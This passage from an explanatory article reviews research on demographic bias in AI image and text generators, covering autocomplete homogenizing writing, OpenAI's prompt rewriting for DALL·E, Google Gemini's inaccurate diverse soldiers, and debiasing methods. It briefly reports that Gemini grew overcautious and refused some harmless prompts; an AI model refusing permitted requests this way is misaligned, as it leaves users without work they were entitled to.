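The two groups' changes therefore differed by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect by psychologists' conventions. The experiment had only 100 participants, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Participants knew the pictures of financial managers were AI-generated. Some may have treated them as evidence about who does the job, which would be sensible if the pictures were accurate. The test covered one occupation, and Glickman and Sharot do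 not establish how long the effect lasts.

Their other experiments suggest that repetition strengthens such effects. In one, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw the answer of an AI system that chose "sad" too often. Half of the groups were sadder. The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. The effect was smaller when participants believed that the answers they saw came from another person.

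In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Compared with working alone, working with an accurate algorithm improved their estimates about as much as working with a biased one distorted them. If this also holds for pictures of people, it supports the workforce target, because viewers would learn from accurate pictures as readily as from skewed ones.

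Neither research team showed anyone a corrected default, such as pictures of financial managers with equal numbers of men and women. Their results are fairly good evidence that skewed images influence judgments, at least briefly, but developers still have to guess how much a particular correction would help.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A text model's defaults can affect people who never write a prompt. Email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence, but users usually can't tell the model which country or culture to draw on, so advising them to write a more specific prompt doesn't help.

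In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

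GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival, but it adapted once the writer had typed enough Indian context. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the essays by Indians who had suggestions and in none by those who didn't. The share of Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without, while the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (13.9% and 12.5%). With so few writers, any of these differences could be due to chance.

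The evidence that suggestions changed people's style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues converted the essays to embeddings and compared each Indian essay with each American essay on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To measure how far each group had moved, the team also compared writers with suggestions in one country to writers without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided Americans, and American writers 0.12 closer to unaided Indians.

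Both shifts are small, and the difference between them is less certain than it appears from the study's statistics, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations even though only 118 people wrote the essays.

A classifier that guessed the writer's country gave a similar result. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, its accuracy was 82.9% without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, since 36 of those 65 writers were Indian. The classifier could therefore hardly tell the two countries' emails apart when writers had suggestions, though 65 emails are too few for a precise figure.

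Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries. Suggestions may also have made essays about Diwali less specific. One Indian participant who wrote without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but GPT-4o had supplied general phrases about joy, warmth and family gatherings. These examples illustrate the difference but don't measure it, because the researchers picked them by hand.

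Users still have a good reason to accept the suggestions, which cut the time spent on each text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions (25% against 19%) but gained less speed from each one, and they changed the wording in slightly more of their texts.

The experiment had no group that received suggestions with an Indian default, so it can't fully separate the effect of Western content from that of autocomplete in general, which also made the Americans' essays more alike. Repeating the test with an Indian default would show how much of the shift a developer could prevent.

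### A rule for firefighters

OpenAI changed a default well before these experiments appeared. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that OpenAI introduced in July 2022 for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the pictures to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied the technique "at the system level", which suggests that it changed the product around the model and not the model's training.

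The company reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no starting figure, so the share of users who said this could have gone from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The measure also doesn't test whether the pictures reflect the world's population, which was the stated target, since ten firefighters could look diverse to a user in California without matching that population.

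The following year, OpenAI was more cautious about its target, writing in the DALL·E 3 system card that its default might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". In an early trial, the people pictured had been mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by instructing ChatGPT, which rewrote users' prompts, to specify more varied people when a prompt left a person's identity open.

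As a side effect, early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In OpenAI's example of a concert with a female violinist and a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African didn't have the same effect. A rewriter that adds a racial term for one person may therefore change how everyone in the group looks.

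OpenAI also chose not to use its most effective version. On the company's own tests of the behaviour it wanted, the system scored 60.8 before the change and 64.0 after it. A second rewriting step with a specially trained model would have raised the score to 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The company released the 64.0 version because of speed, performance and user experience, so a default can reflect a decision about waiting times as well as fairness.

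Outside tests give some evidence of what prompt rewriters do in newer systems. In 2026, Urman and colleagues found that the rewriters for GPT Image 1.5 and Imagen 4 add national clichés to ordinary scenes. A developer who introduces a rewriter to reduce one kind of stereotype can therefore add another.

### Why Gemini drew the wrong soldiers

Google tried a varied default when it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, but it paused pictures of people about three weeks later. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) lists some of the mistakes, including racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white people among the American Founding Fathers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, acknowledged in the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), that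 some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

Raghavan still defended the aim, writing that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, "may want to receive a range of people" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). The Decoder (2024) also quotes the two causes he gave for the failure: Google's tuning for variety had ignored "cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

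Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines and more testing before launch (Michigan Public, 2024).

The soldiers show what goes wrong when a system treats every prompt without a racial term as underspecified. "A firefighter" does leave race open. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race either, but the date and the army largely settle it. Google's explanation doesn't give the exact rule, but a simple version would be

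if the prompt names no group: p(group | prompt) = target(group)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so prompts for a soldier and a firefighter produce the same mix of people. With the world's population as the target, 11% of the soldiers would be white. The chance that all four soldiers in a set would be white is 0.11⁴, or about 1 in 7,000.

An uncorrected model would probably have drawn the soldiers more accurately, for the same reason that it draws too many male mechanics. Captions for both kinds of picture omit what readers take for granted. Some apparent skew is therefore correct information about a particular time and place, and a rule that removes skew everywhere also removes that information.

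A better rule would use the target only when the context leaves the attribute open. This is harder than checking for a racial term, because many prompts only partly settle the attribute. Most American surgeons in 1950 were white men, but some weren't. Drawing them with the demographics of the modern world would misrepresent the period, while always drawing a white man would leave out the exceptions. The developer has to set a threshold for when context overrides the target, and a change that prevents one kind of mistake will tend to cause more of the other.

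Refusing to draw people avoids both mistakes but makes the product less useful. It can also hide stereotypes from an audit, as Nano Banana 2's missing pictures may have done in the test by Dai and colleagues.

The varied default doesn't seem to have remained in every Google product after the pause, judging by the lack of Black and Asian faces in Balestri's pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### Changing the data or the model

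Developers can also intervene before anyone enters a prompt, for example by balancing the training data so that the model has no skew to learn. This seems like the most thorough remedy, but OpenAI called repairing the original dataset "a difficult sociotechnical task" and, for DALL·E 2, worked only on the extra bias that its own filters had added.

The evidence on balancing is mixed. *CLIP the Bias*, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, found that balancing did less to change what each group appears with, so equal numbers of men and women in the whole collection probably wouldn't be enough to correct the skew among nurses. Equal numbers of male and female nurses might not be enough either, because the text embeddings can still link the word "nurse" to women, as in a small experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues.

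OpenAI's work on DALL·E 3 shows how a change to the data can conflict with another aim. The company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures, which had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and reported that this reduced the model's bias against generating women. However, early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes returned suggestive pictures, particularly of women, for innocent prompts. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the looser filters, but they may have contributed. The company added a classifier that detects a suggestive picture and steers a second attempt away from it. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures then fell to 0.7%.

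Another approach edits the embeddings after training. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict a person's gender from CLIP's embedding of a photograph. They removed the direction the classifier had relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. They also added back a neutral average to keep the edited embeddings close to those the model normally handles.

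Classifiers could predict gender from the original embeddings with 94.7% accuracy. An earlier method, which overwrote 100 of the 512 numbers in each embedding, only lowered this to 94.0%. Removing ten directions for gender lowered it to 59.3%, not far above chance, and left information about race and age almost intact. But removing ten directions for race also lowered accuracy for gender, to 68.3%, so correcting one attribute can damage information about another. If a developer edited prompt embeddings in the same way, the generator might also become worse at following a request for a male nurse.

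Adjusted guidance works without changing the data or the trained network. StayFair, developed by Kim and colleagues, changes the blank prompt so that guidance pushes the picture less towards one gender. It had almost no effect on quality. On FLUX.2, a score for how well the pictures matched their prompts went from 28.18 to 28.17, and a score that predicts which pictures people prefer rose slightly.

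Most of the skew remained, though. For each occupation, Kim and colleagues took the gender split at the guidance scale where it was most uneven, then averaged these splits across occupations. On FLUX.2, the average was 44.3 points from even (about 94 to 6) with ordinary guidance and 36.0 points from even (86 to 14) with StayFair.

StayFair can also stabilise models that other methods have already debiased. For one such model, it cut the variation across guidance scales from 19.3 to 9.4 points. It needs a separate adjustment for each prompt, and finding the best one takes many test pictures. A quicker version uses ten. On Stable Diffusion 3, the quicker version lowered the average distance from an even split from 38.8 to 35.8 points, while the full search lowered it to 34.4.

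### Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest fix to add because it works on any generator that accepts text. The simplest rewrite adds a request for diversity. Raza and colleagues added one to prompts for five occupations and made ten pictures for each combination of generator, occupation and prompt. The pictures of nurses changed as follows.

| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt |
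|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 30% | 29% | 0% | 20% |
| Imagen 4 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 100% | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |

With the diversity prompt, only Imagen 4's images of nurses became clearly more varied by both gender and race, with a mix of Asian and Black nurses. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from showing only white women to showing only Black women. The same kind of switch happened with other jobs. Grok-2, for example, showed only men as chief executives with the plain prompt and only women with the diversity prompt.

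With only ten pictures, the true share of women could be as low as about 70% even if all ten show women. The percentages for race also leave out people who looked Latino or Middle Eastern. DALL·E 3 may be a special case, because OpenAI's rewriter had probably changed the "plain" prompts. That could explain why 70% of the chief executives it drew were women and 80% looked Asian before anyone asked for diversity. But the reversals in the other models are too large to dismiss.

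One likely cause is that the generator makes each picture separately, while diversity is a property of the set. If the model has learned that "diverse" usually goes with a Black woman, it can follow the instruction correctly in ten separate pictures of a nurse and return ten Black women, replacing one typical result with another.

The system in *Who Defines Fairness?*, from April 2026, avoids this by dividing the set in advance. A language model looks up the demographic makeup of an occupation, cites its sources and rates its confidence. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the groups to match the target. If the target is equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, it splits ten pictures of nurses into three, three and four. For a single picture, the natural extension would be to pick a group at random, so that the shares match the target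 over many users.

The paper tested 30 occupations with 50 pictures per target and measured the distance from the target as

error = Σ (observed share − target share)²

The average error on Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, fell from 0.129 to 0.030, measured against a target of equal shares for three skin-tone groups. For comparison, a split of 59%, 33% and 8% has an error of about 0.13, and a split of 46%, 33% and 21% has an error of about 0.03. Among people shown in high-status jobs such as doctor, the share with dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%. The error also fell on the three other generators tested, all older models.

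The paper compared this with three earlier methods on the same occupations.

| Method | What it changes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | Adds fixed phrases to the prompt | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | Adds prompt embeddings learned from reference photographs | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | Steers the picture while the model removes noise | 0.086 |
| Declared target | Divides the set among separate prompts | 0.030 |

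EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the output more skewed than it was without correction, because they pushed every kind of job towards dark skin. In low-status jobs, where the uncorrected model already skewed towards dark skin, 93% of the people in EntiGen's pictures had dark skin. The paper's explanation is markedness, meaning that captions often mention dark skin and seldom mention light skin, so the phrase "dark skin" changes a picture a lot while "light skin" hardly changes it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. Fair Diffusion did better on average, but it also made low-status jobs more skewed towards dark skin.

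The comparison favours the new method because it measures every method against equal shares of three skin-tone groups, the target the new method was given. The paper also didn't test whether naming a skin tone changes the clothing, setting or expression. If a prompt for a dark-skinned nurse also produced a poorer hospital, the pictures would still be stereotyped even with equal shares of each skin-tone group.

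A declared target lets outsiders check what the developer was aiming for, which users of DALL·E 2 and Gemini couldn't easily do. But the system also needs to recognise when the context already determines who should appear, and none of the paper's 36 prompts describes a historical scene. For "a German soldier in 1943", the language model might find good figures and set a target that is almost entirely white. If it reported low confidence, the system would fall back on equal shares of six skin types and repeat Google's mistake.
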